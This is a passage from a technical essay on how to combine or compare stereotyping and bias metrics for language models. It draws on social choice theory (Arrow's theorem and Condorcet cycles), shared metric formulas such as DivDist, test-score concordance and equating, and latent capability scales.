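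A Borda count is good enough for a rough order when the list of models is fixed and most differences are larger than the noise. An auditor can check whether the order is stable by leaving out each model in turn.

### Majority comparison and cycles

The auditor can instead compare two models at a time and prefer the one that does better on more metrics. Other models then have no influence on the result, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out. A and B tie on two metrics, so suppose the auditor adds the gap between groups' average fear ratings, along with a new model C:

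| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment distance | A (0.02) | B (0.15) | C (0.20) |
| Marked words | B (3) | C (8) | A (14) |
| Fear gap | C (0.01) | A (0.03) | B (0.05) |

Model A beats B on sentiment distance and the fear gap, B beats C on sentiment distance and marked words, and C beats A on marked words and the fear gap. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so there is no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. A Borda count also produces a tie, with three points for each model.

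Real evaluations produce such cycles too. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

That figure overstates how common cycles are, because it requires only one of many possible trios of models to form a cycle. If three metrics ordered three models at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would form a cycle, or about 6%. Larger sets of models contain more trios, so they are more likely to contain a cycle. When Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models on three accuracy metrics, the majority ranking was always consistent. With one accuracy metric and two metrics of speed and length, it was consistent 81% of the time. Marked words, sentiment distance and emotional ratings are probably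 more like the mixed metrics than like the three accuracy metrics.

Even when there is a cycle, one model may still beat all the others, and the auditor can choose it. If none does, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data. Majority comparison gave a consistent ranking on 40, a clear winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19. For A, B and C, the shortlist contains all three models, so the auditor has to choose on other grounds.

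### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such difficulties affect every rule for merging rankings. His theorem concerns voters, but Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, shows that criteria such as accuracy and simplicity can take the voters' place when scientists choose between theories. Metrics can do so too. With at least two metrics and three models, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while meeting these four conditions:

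- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every metric puts A ahead of B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single metric settles the overall order of two models every time it prefers one of them.

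Each method therefore has to give something up:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Dominance | A complete ranking |
| Borda count and mean win rate | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Majority comparison | A ranking free of cycles |
| Strict order of priority among metrics | Non-dictatorship |

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) observes that benchmark designers usually aim for a complete ranking despite the theorem.

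The unrestricted domain is the condition most likely to fail in practice, since real metrics don't produce every combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues point to cases where the models can be placed on a line, such as from small to large, and each metric's results are best at one point and get worse on either side. With an odd number of metrics, majority comparison then never produces a cycle. In tests on many sets of models and metrics, this pattern held for all 57 MMLU subjects in 99% of cases when all the metrics measured accuracy, but in only 33% when they included speed or length.

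Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, whereas metrics give scores. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores doesn't avoid Arrow's result if the unit and zero of each metric are arbitrary. BOLD's rescaling turns two models' average valence ratings of 6 and 7 into 0.25 and 0.5, but another choice of unit and zero could turn them into any two numbers in the same order. The two scores therefore show only which model's is higher. A third model's score of 9 would add information, because the gap from 7 to 9 is twice the gap from 6 to 7 whatever the unit and zero. But Arrow's independence condition forbids using the third model to compare the other two, so only the rankings are left and his result still holds.

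Sen, and later Kevin Roberts in 1980, studied how scores can be combined when they are comparable across metrics. If an analyst can equate a difference in scores on one metric with a difference on another, a weighted sum meets all of Arrow's conditions. If the analyst can tell which score on one metric is as bad as a given score on another, judging each model by its worst result also works. The geometric mean needs neither kind of comparison, but it works only if ratios of scores are meaningful.

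The three stereotyping metrics also differ in scale type. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that plausible conditions for combining such mixed scales can't all hold. One response is to reduce every metric to ranks, which loses information. Another is to add structure to the weaker scales, for example with Borda points, but the added structure is arbitrary. Hedden and Nebel still reject the conclusion that overall comparisons are impossible. They argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation, though they don't defend any particular method.

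There is also no clear reason to treat metrics like voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen argued that using information beyond people's rankings may be justified when a planner ranks policies, even if it isn't in an election. An auditor is more like the planner. The auditor has no duty to give each metric equal influence, and may know that one metric is noisy or that another detects a more serious problem.

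### Limits for each metric

An auditor can set a limit for each metric and require a model to pass all of them. The limits don't need a common unit, because the auditor compares each result only with its own limit. A very low sentiment distance can't make up for too many marked words, and adding another model to the comparison doesn't change any result.

The choice of limits affects how A and B compare. With limits of 20 marked words and a distance of 0.10, A passes and B fails, but limits of 10 and 0.20 reverse the result. A pass-or-fail result also hides the size of differences. Distances of 0.001 and 0.099 both pass a limit of 0.10, while 0.101 fails. If several models pass, or none does, the auditor needs another way to choose between them.

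An acceptable model is more likely to fail by chance when it is tested on more metrics. If it has a 5% chance of exceeding each limit through noise, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one of three metrics 14% of the time and at least one of ten 40% of the time. Auditors can reduce these failures by collecting more text or by failing a model only when its result exceeds the limit by more than the margin of error.

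None of the three stereotyping metrics comes with an agreed limit, but there are several places to look for one:

- **Chance.** An auditor could set the limit at the top of the range that shuffled group labels produce. That marks the smallest detectable difference, which may be too small to matter.
- **Human writing.** An auditor could require a model to do no worse than a human source such as Wikipedia. This limit would accept whatever stereotypes the human writers have.
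- **The previous model.** A developer could require each release to be no worse than the last on any metric. This prevents a gradual decline over several updates, but it accepts the first model's faults and may block a release that is much better on two metrics and slightly worse on the third.
- **People the system affects.** They can decide how much unfairness they would tolerate, or rate how harmful particular results are.

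In the credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues, the 26 participants made 128 choices, each combining a characteristic such as age with a fairness metric and a limit. For the most common combinations, the average limit was between 3.2% and 6%, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. No participant chose demographic parity, a popular metric among experts that compares groups' overall rates of good outcomes.

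These limits don't transfer easily to other metrics. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may not be comparable. A 5% deviation could mean that one applicant in 20 would get a different rating at another age, or that two groups' approval rates differ by five percentage points. Applying a 5% limit to marked words would require deciding what the 5% is a percentage of.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different characteristics, and 28 of the 128 choices involved a custom metric, usually a combination of existing ones. Some participants wanted qualified applicants from both groups to have equal chances and each person's rating to stay the same if a characteristic such as gender changed. Luo and colleagues suggest applying such combinations by requiring every metric to pass, weighting the metrics, or putting them in order of priority. Their software recorded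 the custom metrics but couldn't calculate them, so the study doesn't show which approach participants would prefer once they saw the results.

### Putting metrics in order of priority

Under a strict order of priority, the auditor chooses the model with the best result on the most important metric and uses the next metric only to break ties. This ranks all the models, and the order of any two doesn't depend on the others. But exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so the less important metrics rarely affect the ranking. If sentiment distance comes first, a model with a distance of 0.100 and 40 marked words beats one with a distance of 0.101 and no marked words.

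Treating small differences as ties can bring back cycles. Suppose the auditor ignores differences in distance of up to 0.02 and then compares marked words:

| Model | Sentiment distance | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.100 | 12 |
| Q | 0.115 | 8 |
| R | 0.130 | 4 |

Q beats P because their distances count as tied and Q has fewer marked words. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because their distances differ by 0.03, which is too much to count as a tie.

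The auditor could avoid the cycle by combining a limit with a priority: reject every model with a distance above 0.12, then choose the remaining model with the fewest marked words, which here is Q. This suits uses in which one kind of failure is unacceptable and the other differences are a matter of preference. For a children's writing assistant, the auditor might first reject models that exceed a strict limit on hostile text, then compare how often the rest use clichés.

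Priorities can change as people learn more. In the credit study, 10 of the 26 participants revised theirs after choosing metrics, mostly by moving one item. An auditor should therefore let people explore the metrics before recording their priorities. The auditor should also settle the order before anyone sees how the candidate models score, so that no one can choose the order that makes a favoured model win.

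### Reporting results side by side

Evaluation toolkits often keep metrics separate. Amazon's fmeval gives separate scores for accuracy, robustness, factual knowledge, toxicity and stereotyping. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) is a package with separate functions for bias metrics based on word embeddings, word probabilities and generated text. HELM has separate leaderboards for accuracy, fairness and robustness, but it uses win rates to combine the tasks within each one.

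Developers' reports may contain little to combine, since BBQ is the only bias benchmark in some of them. Composites such as IRIS are still in use.

A set of separate results preserves the size of each difference and doesn't depend on other models. It also lets readers with different uses in mind reach different decisions. However, it doesn't give an overall verdict, and readers may struggle with a long list. Schwöbel and colleagues kept fmeval to a few evaluations because they thought the large number of scores in HELM might be hard for some users to interpret.

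Each result is easier to use if the report includes its margin of error, the value expected by chance and a result for a familiar model. For sentiment distance, the report should also name the classifier and show which group got the more negative text. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a distance of 0.02 is noise or a real difference.

Even a single score can combine different results. fmeval's main stereotyping score is a model's result on CrowS-Pairs, which covers nine categories, including race, religion and age. A score of 0.5 is neutral. If a model prefers the stereotype in 70% of the pairs about religion and 30% of an equal number of pairs about age, its average over the two categories is 0.5. fmeval also reports each category separately, which would show the difference.

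## Metrics built on one shared formula

Ranks and limits work around the lack of a common scale, but researchers have also tried to build metrics from one formula so that the results might be comparable from the start. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah did this for metrics of how a system performs for different groups. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) did it for metrics of how strongly a text or model associates a group with a concept such as a profession.

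### A scoring function and a comparison function

Czarnowska and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias, found 26 metrics that met their criteria, and wrote 22 of them with the same two parts. A scoring function, $\phi$, summarizes the results on a set of texts, for example as an error rate or as the full set of sentiment scores. A comparison function, $d$, turns the scores of two or more groups into one number, for example by subtraction. The parts go together in three ways:

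$$\text{pairwise}=\frac1N\sum_{\{a,b\}}d\big(\phi(S_a),\phi(S_b)\big),\qquad \text{background}=\frac1N\sum_{a}d\big(\phi(B_a),\phi(S_a)\big)$$

$$\text{multi-group}=d\big(\phi(S_1),\dots,\phi(S_k)\big)$$

$S_a$ is the set of texts about group $a$, $B_a$ is the background for that group, and $N$ is usually the number of comparisons. The multi-group form compares all the groups at once. For example, $d$ can be the gap between the highest and lowest score. Each form also has a version that compares scores within each template and then averages over templates.

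Huang and colleagues' group metric uses the background form, and their individual metric uses the pairwise form. In both, $\phi$ returns all the sentiment scores and $d$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance. A gap in psycholinguistic norms is simpler, because $\phi$ returns a group's average rating and $d$ is subtraction.

The marked-words method came two years after the survey, but it nearly fits the background form. The background is the default group's texts, which Czarnowska and colleagues suggest using to test whether a system treats disadvantaged groups differently from a privileged one. If $\phi$ is a word's log-odds and $d$ is subtraction, the result is the log-odds ratio. The z-score also requires the ratio's standard error, which depends on how often the word occurs. So $\phi$ has to return the count of every word, and $d$ counts the words whose z-score exceeds 1.96.

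Two details still don't fit the pairwise form. The prior comes from the rest of the dataset, so $d$ needs a third input besides the two sets of counts. A group such as Black women also has two backgrounds, the White personas and the men's personas, and a word has to stand out from both. Direction is less of a problem because *Marked Pedagogies* keeps words with a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the count is the same whichever group comes first. That rule would work in the pairwise form too.

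| Metric | Scoring function | Comparison function | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment distance | All sentiment scores | Wasserstein-1 distance | Points on the classifier's scale |
| Psycholinguistic norms | Average rating | Subtraction | Points on the rating scale |
| Marked words | Count of every word | Number of words with z above 1.96 | Words |

All three metrics now have roughly the same form, but their units differ as much as before. The shared formula doesn't specify $\phi$ or $d$, so it can express almost any comparison between groups. Two of the four metrics that didn't fit the formula would also match it if the background could have its own scoring function.

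*Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) expresses word frequencies, dictionary-based sentiment and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as differences between weighted averages over a vocabulary. An analyst can then chart which words contribute most to any of these measures. But contributions to sentiment are still in rating points, while contributions to the divergence are in units of information.

### What the choice of parameters changes

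Czarnowska and colleagues tested the metrics on two sentiment classifiers and on a program that finds names of people and places in text. They filled templates with terms for groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. Each of these attributes had 60 sentiment templates, of which 20 were positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative.

The scoring function mattered most. Two of the metrics have the same form and comparison function, but one uses the false positive rate (here, how often the classifier labels negative sentences as positive) and the other uses the false negative rate (how often it labels positive sentences as negative). For the group "cis", people whose gender matches the one recorded at birth, the metric using the false negative rate showed a prominent gap and the one using the false positive rate showed none. The classifier had trouble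 only with positive sentences about that group, so an auditor who picked the false positive metric would have missed the problem.

The number of groups, $N$, also affects the score. As originally published, both of those metrics add up the gaps for all groups without dividing by $N$. If every group were 0.02 away from the background, the total would be 0.06 for the study's three age groups and 0.26 for its 13 disability groups. Another metric adds up the gaps for all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups, so with 13 groups its result is six times the average gap. When Czarnowska and colleagues corrected the formulas, the measured bias was much lower. This kind of mismatch is a matter of convention, and it becomes visible when the metrics are written in a shared formula.

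A ratio can make a small difference between low rates look large, as in the vehicle insurance data, and a significant difference between high rates look small. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that a ratio is hard to interpret without the original rates.

A significance test measures how surprising a difference would be if the groups were alike, not how large the difference is. Nationality had the smallest gaps of the seven attributes, yet on one of the classifiers a test of its differences gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The z-score in marked words belongs with these tests, although it is used where the other metrics have a comparison function. The log-odds ratio would match those metrics better because, unlike the z-score, it doesn't systematically grow as the researcher collects more text.

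Czarnowska and colleagues note that results under their scheme are still not fully comparable after normalization, because different scoring functions measure different aspects of bias. They advise choosing the form that suits the question first, then the scoring function that captures the harm, and only then the comparison function.

### Divergence from a stated reference

Bommasani and Liang wanted bias measures for texts and for models' internal representations that would "yield comparable measurements", so that a researcher could tell whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data. They call the framework DivDist, for "divergence between distributions".

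The first step is to measure how strongly a concept goes with each group, which gives one number per group, $s_1$ to $s_k$. The second is to divide each number by their sum, which turns them into shares. The third is to add up how far the shares $p_i$ are from a reference $q_i$, which states what the shares would be if there were no bias:

$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{s_1+\dots+s_k},\qquad \text{bias}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}|p_i-q_i|$$

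Suppose 30 passages about carpenters mention men and 10 mention women, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the reference is equal association, each share is 0.25 away from 0.5, and the bias is 0.5. With two groups and an equal reference, the formula reduces to the difference between the two strengths divided by their sum, which is 20/40 here.

A different reference gives a different answer for the same 40 passages:

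| Reference | Men's and women's shares | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A workforce that is 75% men | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 |
| Training data with 90% men | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.3 |

Bommasani and Liang argue that bias is always relative in this way, and that earlier measures concealed this because their reference was built in and unstated. A translation system that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data has no bias relative to that data, but may have a lot relative to a social ideal. The result also needs a direction, because the formula adds up absolute differences. In the last row of the table, the passages are more balanced than the training data, but a reader has to look at the shares to find that out.

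A reference distribution can be hard to choose, even when it is stated explicitly. In their survey of fairness datasets, Zhang and colleagues compared one dataset's mix of groups with US population statistics where reliable figures existed. They found no such figures for ability, age and body type, so they used equal shares instead. A zero for gender therefore means that the dataset matches the population, while a zero for age means that all age groups are equally common in it.

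*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, uses measures of this kind with a reference that gives each group an equal share, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include them in their software package. HELM halves the sum of the differences, and the highest possible score depends on how many groups the researcher compares. It is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three racial groups, so a score of 0.5 is the worst possible result for gender but three quarters of the worst for race.

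### Whether counts and cosines share a unit

For word embeddings, DivDist measures association by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose "carpenter" has a similarity of 0.30 to words for men and 0.25 to words for women. Their shares of the total are about 0.545 and 0.455, so the bias against a reference of equal shares is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

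The same formula gives 0.5 for the passages and 0.09 for the embeddings. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but the passages aren't necessarily five and a half times as biased, because the formula's inputs are different kinds of quantity. The 0.75 is the proportion of passages that mention men, three out of four, while the 0.545 is a similarity divided by the sum of two similarities, not a proportion of items.

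Dividing by the sum also assumes that zero means "no association". That holds for counts, where zero means no passages. It is less clear for cosines, because in some embeddings most words are fairly similar to one another, which raises all the cosines. If both similarities were 0.20 higher, the gap would still be 0.05, but the bias would fall from 0.09 to 0.05. If both were 0.20 lower, the bias would rise to 0.33. If one similarity were negative, its share would be negative too.

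*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) makes the same assumption in a study of reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Because reward models use different scales, the paper divides the largest gap between groups by the average score. But many reward models learn only which of two answers people prefer, so their training doesn't fix a zero point. Adding a constant to every score would change the measured bias without changing which answers the model prefers.

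Bommasani and Liang's results show how much the two kinds of measurement differ. The values below appear to be the women's share minus one half, so they run from −0.5 (entirely male) to 0.5 (entirely female) and are half as large as the values the formula gives. The probe is a small classifier trained on human annotations to tell whether BERT's representation of a word in a sentence has a male or a female association. Its results are counts, like those for the text.

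| Word | Wikipedia text, counts by people | BERT, counts by probe | BERT, cosines | Word2Vec, cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | −0.500 | −0.384 | −0.020 | −0.128 |
| Soldier | −0.473 | −0.389 | −0.025 | −0.041 |
| Nurse | 0.373 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.119 |
| Businesswoman | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.058 | 0.174 |

Both BERT columns describe the same model's representations of Wikipedia text. Across the eight words in the published table, the average distance from zero is 0.30 with the probe and 0.04 with cosines. No single factor converts one column to the other, because the probe's value is 19 times as large as the cosine value for "carpenter" but only 1.7 times as large for "nurse". With cosines, "nurse" also scores as slightly more female than "businesswoman", a word that can only refer to a woman.

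A formal analysis by Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, helps to explain what DivDist does achieve. They argue that scores from different embeddings are comparable only if the highest and lowest possible values are the same in every embedding. A plain difference between two cosines fails this test. Its maximum depends on how far apart the words for men and women lie in a given model. (They list values for ten models from 0.198 to 5.206, but their own definition allows no more than 2, so the exact figures are doubtful.)

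DivDist meets the shared-range condition for two groups. In any embedding that distinguishes the groups at all, a word could be at right angles to one group and not to the other, which gives a bias of 1. But Schröder and colleagues treat a shared range as necessary, not sufficient. They proved that the effect size of WEAT, an older test for embeddings, always has the same limits. Yet when they measured it on two selections of job titles in the model DistilBERT, the selection that separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly got the lower score.

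*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) also requires every measure of how fairly people share resources to return a number from 0 to 1. This again sets the range without defining the unit.

### How DivDist performed in tests

Bommasani and Liang tested their measures more thoroughly than most designers of bias metrics do. Five researchers labelled the same 40 passages and agreed well. For eight words on Wikipedia, automatic counts of words that occur together had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human judgments when the passages were three sentences long.

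They also checked whether bias in word embeddings follows real employment. These are the rank correlations between measured gender bias and US labour statistics, first across the decades of the twentieth century and then across 104 professions in 2010:

| Measure | Across decades | Across professions |
|---|---|---|
| DivDist | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Garg and colleagues, cosine | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.51 |
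| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Manzini and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.19 |

DivDist clearly does better than the last two, and it handles three racial groups, which most earlier measures can't. But two older measures predicted the gender mix of professions better. The result across decades also rests on few observations. The published values are consistent with a comparison of ten decades, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 would then run from about 0.4 to 0.96. Two quantities that each changed steadily over a century will also correlate whether or not they are related. A rank correlation supports the order of the results, but it can't show how strong a bias of 0.09 is.

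Bommasani and Liang's robustness tests have the same limit. When they replaced division by the sum with softmax, another way of turning numbers into shares, the new results had rank correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 with the old ones. The order within each setting was stable, but the amounts can change a great deal. Applying softmax directly to the numbers in the carpenter example raises the bias from 0.5 to 1.0 for the counts and lowers it from 0.09 to 0.025 for the cosines. The bias for the counts goes from about five and a half times the bias for the cosines to 40 times.

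Their study of GPT-2 relied on the claim of comparability to compare the model's training data, its internal representations of that data and 250,000 texts it had generated. The representations scored as more biased than the training data, and the generated texts as slightly less biased. If the signs have the same meaning as in the table of professions, the representations were closer to the US stereotype than the training data for seven of the eight words, and the generated texts were further from it for seven. The exception for the representations was "carpenter", which had the largest change of all, and the exception for the generated texts was "businesswoman".

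In the first of these comparisons, Bommasani and Liang scored the training data with automatic counts but the representations with a probe that imitates human annotators. On Wikipedia, the annotators' judgments were already further from zero than the automatic counts for seven of the eight words. A probe that learned from people could therefore give more extreme values even if training had amplified nothing. The comparison between training data and generated text is sounder because it uses the same automatic count for both.

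Bommasani and Liang also examined eight attempts by other researchers to remove bias from word embeddings. Each attempt improved the measure it was designed to improve. When measured with DivDist, bias fell in only one of the eight. Bommasani and Liang describe the other seven as increases, but the published figures show six increases and one result that stayed at 0.018.

Six of the eight cases targeted the measure by Manzini and colleagues, which adds a word's similarities to two groups when it should subtract them. Lowering that sum also lowers the number DivDist divides by. If similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 both drop by 0.15, their gap stays the same, but DivDist's result rises from 0.09 to 0.20. This could explain some of the increases but not all of them, since in one case the targeted measure fell by only 15% while DivDist's result tripled, from 0.008 to 0.024.

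### The stereotyping metrics in DivDist's form

An auditor could apply DivDist to two kinds of data from the case study, word counts and average sentiment. Suppose "petite" occurs 30 times in a model's texts about women and 10 times in an equal amount of text about men. The bias is 0.5 relative to a reference with equal shares for women and men. Now suppose texts about bakers have an average sentiment of 0.60 and texts about accountants 0.47. If the auditor treats these averages as strengths of association, the bias is 0.13/1.07, or 0.12.

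Each result from the formula specifies its groups and its reference, and the shares show the direction. If two auditors disagree about "petite", they can check whether they counted differently or chose different references.

But the sentiment result still depends on the classifier's scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same averages are 0.20 and −0.06. The shares become 1.43 and −0.43, and the "bias" is 1.86, above the supposed maximum of 1. The two results also describe different features of language.

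Putting many metrics into one piece of software has the same benefits and limits as sharing a formula. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov et al., 2026) offers 33 metrics through a common interface, which makes it easy to measure a model again after an attempt to reduce its bias. According to the paper, the meaning of any result depends on the dataset and scoring instrument behind it, so *FairLMs* also includes 14 checks of those components. An auditor who keeps the dataset, instrument and reference fixed can compare two models on one of these metrics, but comparing a word count with a sentiment score requires evidence from outside the formula.

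## Tying metrics to a shared outside standard

Researchers could collect outside evidence of how two metrics relate by running both on many models and matching the results statistically, as testing companies do with exams. Or they could collect people's ratings of how harmful the texts are and work out what rating to expect for each value of each metric.

### Matching percentiles

Applicants to American colleges can take the SAT, which has a maximum score of 1600, or the ACT, which has a maximum of 36. Colleges use a table called a concordance to compare applicants who took different tests. In the Louisiana Board of Regents' *ACT SAT Concordance 2018* (2018), an ACT score of 24 matches an SAT score of 1160 to 1190. The tests' publishers produced the table together, and ACT (2018) reports that they used the scores of nearly 600,000 students who had taken both tests.

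A concordance matches scores that have the same percentile:

$$e(x)=G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of students who score $x$ or lower on the first test, and $G^{-1}$ gives the score on the second test with the same share of students at or below it. According to the College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison*, matched scores have the same rank within a group of students, but one doesn't perfectly predict the other. The College Board also warns against using the table to convert averages. An auditor with a similar table for pairs of groups therefore shouldn't use it to convert a model's average over many pairs.

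Percentile matching works on any two sets of numbers, even unrelated ones. If the sample contains only models A (14 marked words, distance 0.02) and B (3 marked words, distance 0.15), percentile matching pairs 14 marked words with a distance of 0.15 because each is the highest value on its metric, even though model A's distance is only 0.02. The two values share a rank, but that is no reason to think they are equally bad.

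### The stricter requirements of equating

Testing companies also convert scores between versions of the same exam, so that nobody gains by sitting an easier one. They call this equating. The calculation can be the same as for a concordance, but equated scores are supposed to be interchangeable. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements for equating and notes that real tests seldom meet them perfectly. Marked words and sentiment distance clearly fail two of them:

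| Requirement | Marked words and sentiment distance |
|---|---|
| Both measure the same construct | Not met, since one depends on word choice and the other on tone |
| Both use the same testing conditions | Possible, if researchers compute both on the same texts |
| Both are highly and equally reliable | Unknown, but a second batch of texts would show it |
| Test-takers have no reason to prefer either | Not met, since A's developer would choose the distance and B's the word count |
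| The conversion is the same in every population | Unknown |
| Converting there and back returns the original score | Met by percentile matching, apart from ties |

The conversion between two tests can change with the population. Dorans and Holland (2000) explain in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* that an equating should by definition be the same for every population, and they propose a way to measure how far a conversion departs from this. Moses reports that one concordance between the ACT and the SAT differed between men and women and between racial groups. Mathematics made up half of that SAT score but only a quarter of the ACT score, so a group relatively strong in mathematics tended to have higher SAT scores for the same ACT score.

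The same problem could arise with language models. Suppose that models trained only to predict text average 5 marked words and a distance of 0.15, while chat models, which developers have tuned to be pleasant, average 15 words and 0.05. Within each type, the standard deviations are 5 words and 0.04. For the first type, 10 marked words is one standard deviation above average and matches a distance of 0.19. For chat models, 10 words is one standard deviation below average and matches 0.01. A table based on equal numbers of both types would match 10 words with 0.10, which is wrong for both types.

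A concordance is also a poor way to predict one metric from another unless the two correlate strongly. Moses gives a formula for how much it reduces the typical prediction error, compared with guessing the average every time:

$$\text{reduction}=1-\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The correlation $r$ has to be at least 0.875 to cut the error in half. At 0.5, the concordance does no better than guessing the average, and below that it does worse. Regression, which is designed to minimize the error, never does worse in the sample used to fit it:

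| Correlation | Change in error with a concordance | Change in error with regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | −50% | −52% |
| 0.67 | −19% | −26% |
| 0.50 | 0% | −13% |
| 0.12 | +33% | −1% |

Studies of bias metrics have found many correlations near the bottom of this table. The 0.67 is the correlation between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs after researchers cleaned and balanced both.

### How capability benchmarks got a common scale

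Researchers have managed to put tests of AI capability on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a latent-variable model, which explains many observed scores by a quantity that nobody observes directly. They gave each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

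A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predict scores closest to the real ones.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. To ensure enough overlap, the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

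The formula doesn't determine a zero point or a unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. These choices are as arbitrary as the zero of the Celsius scale, but they fix the same zero and unit for every benchmark.

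On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%. A score of 83% on WinoGrande therefore corresponds to 23% on the harder benchmark. Researchers can check this conversion against real results, unlike the exchange rate in a composite score.

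On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some errors were consistent, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

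A capability score of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues also compared the scale with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and each additional unit corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long. Stereotyping metrics would need a similar outside comparison, because even a perfectly consistent scale wouldn't show how much harm one unit represents.

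### What a stereotyping scale would need

A latent scale for stereotyping would need results from many models on several metrics, all collected in the same way. It would also need different formulas for different metrics, because a marked-word count has no natural maximum and noise keeps a sentiment distance above zero. Above all, one common factor would have to explain most of the differences between models.

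Weak correlations are evidence against a single factor shared by all the metrics. If one factor influences all the metrics equally and nothing else connects them, the correlation between any two metrics equals the share of each metric's variation that comes from the factor. With a correlation of 0.12, that share is 12%. Software would still assign every model a stereotyping score, but most of the variation in each metric would come from something else.

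Three metrics are too few to test for a common factor. If the correlations between them are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, a factor that correlates 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the metrics reproduces these numbers exactly, because the correlation between any two metrics is the product of their correlations with the factor. But the factor's three correlations can be adjusted to fit most sets of three positive correlations, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the factor exists. A test would require at least four metrics.

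Even a strong common factor might not measure stereotyping. Longer responses tend to produce more marked words and more extreme VADER scores, so the factor could reflect response length instead. The factor also depends on which metrics are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on their scale. An analyst who included five sentiment metrics and one word count would probably find a factor that mostly measures sentiment.

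Results from questionnaires show why agreement between instruments isn't enough. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. The two scores were related as theory and human studies would predict. But models with higher sexism scores didn't write more sexist reference letters, models with higher racism scores didn't give more biased housing recommendations, and some of the correlations between scores and behavior were negative. A scale built from these questionnaires could have looked consistent and still misled someone choosing a model to write letters.

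Jung and colleagues also decided against factor analysis, the usual way to look for common factors, because it is unclear how to sample language models properly. Researchers can draw people at random from a country's population, but models come in families that share training data and methods, and nobody has defined the population they are supposed to represent.

### Ratings of harm as the standard

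Metrics don't have to agree with one another if each of them helps to predict how harmful people find a model's texts. Let $h$ be the average harm rating of a model's texts about a group, $x$ the number of marked words and $y$ the sentiment distance. The simplest model is

$$h=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2y$$

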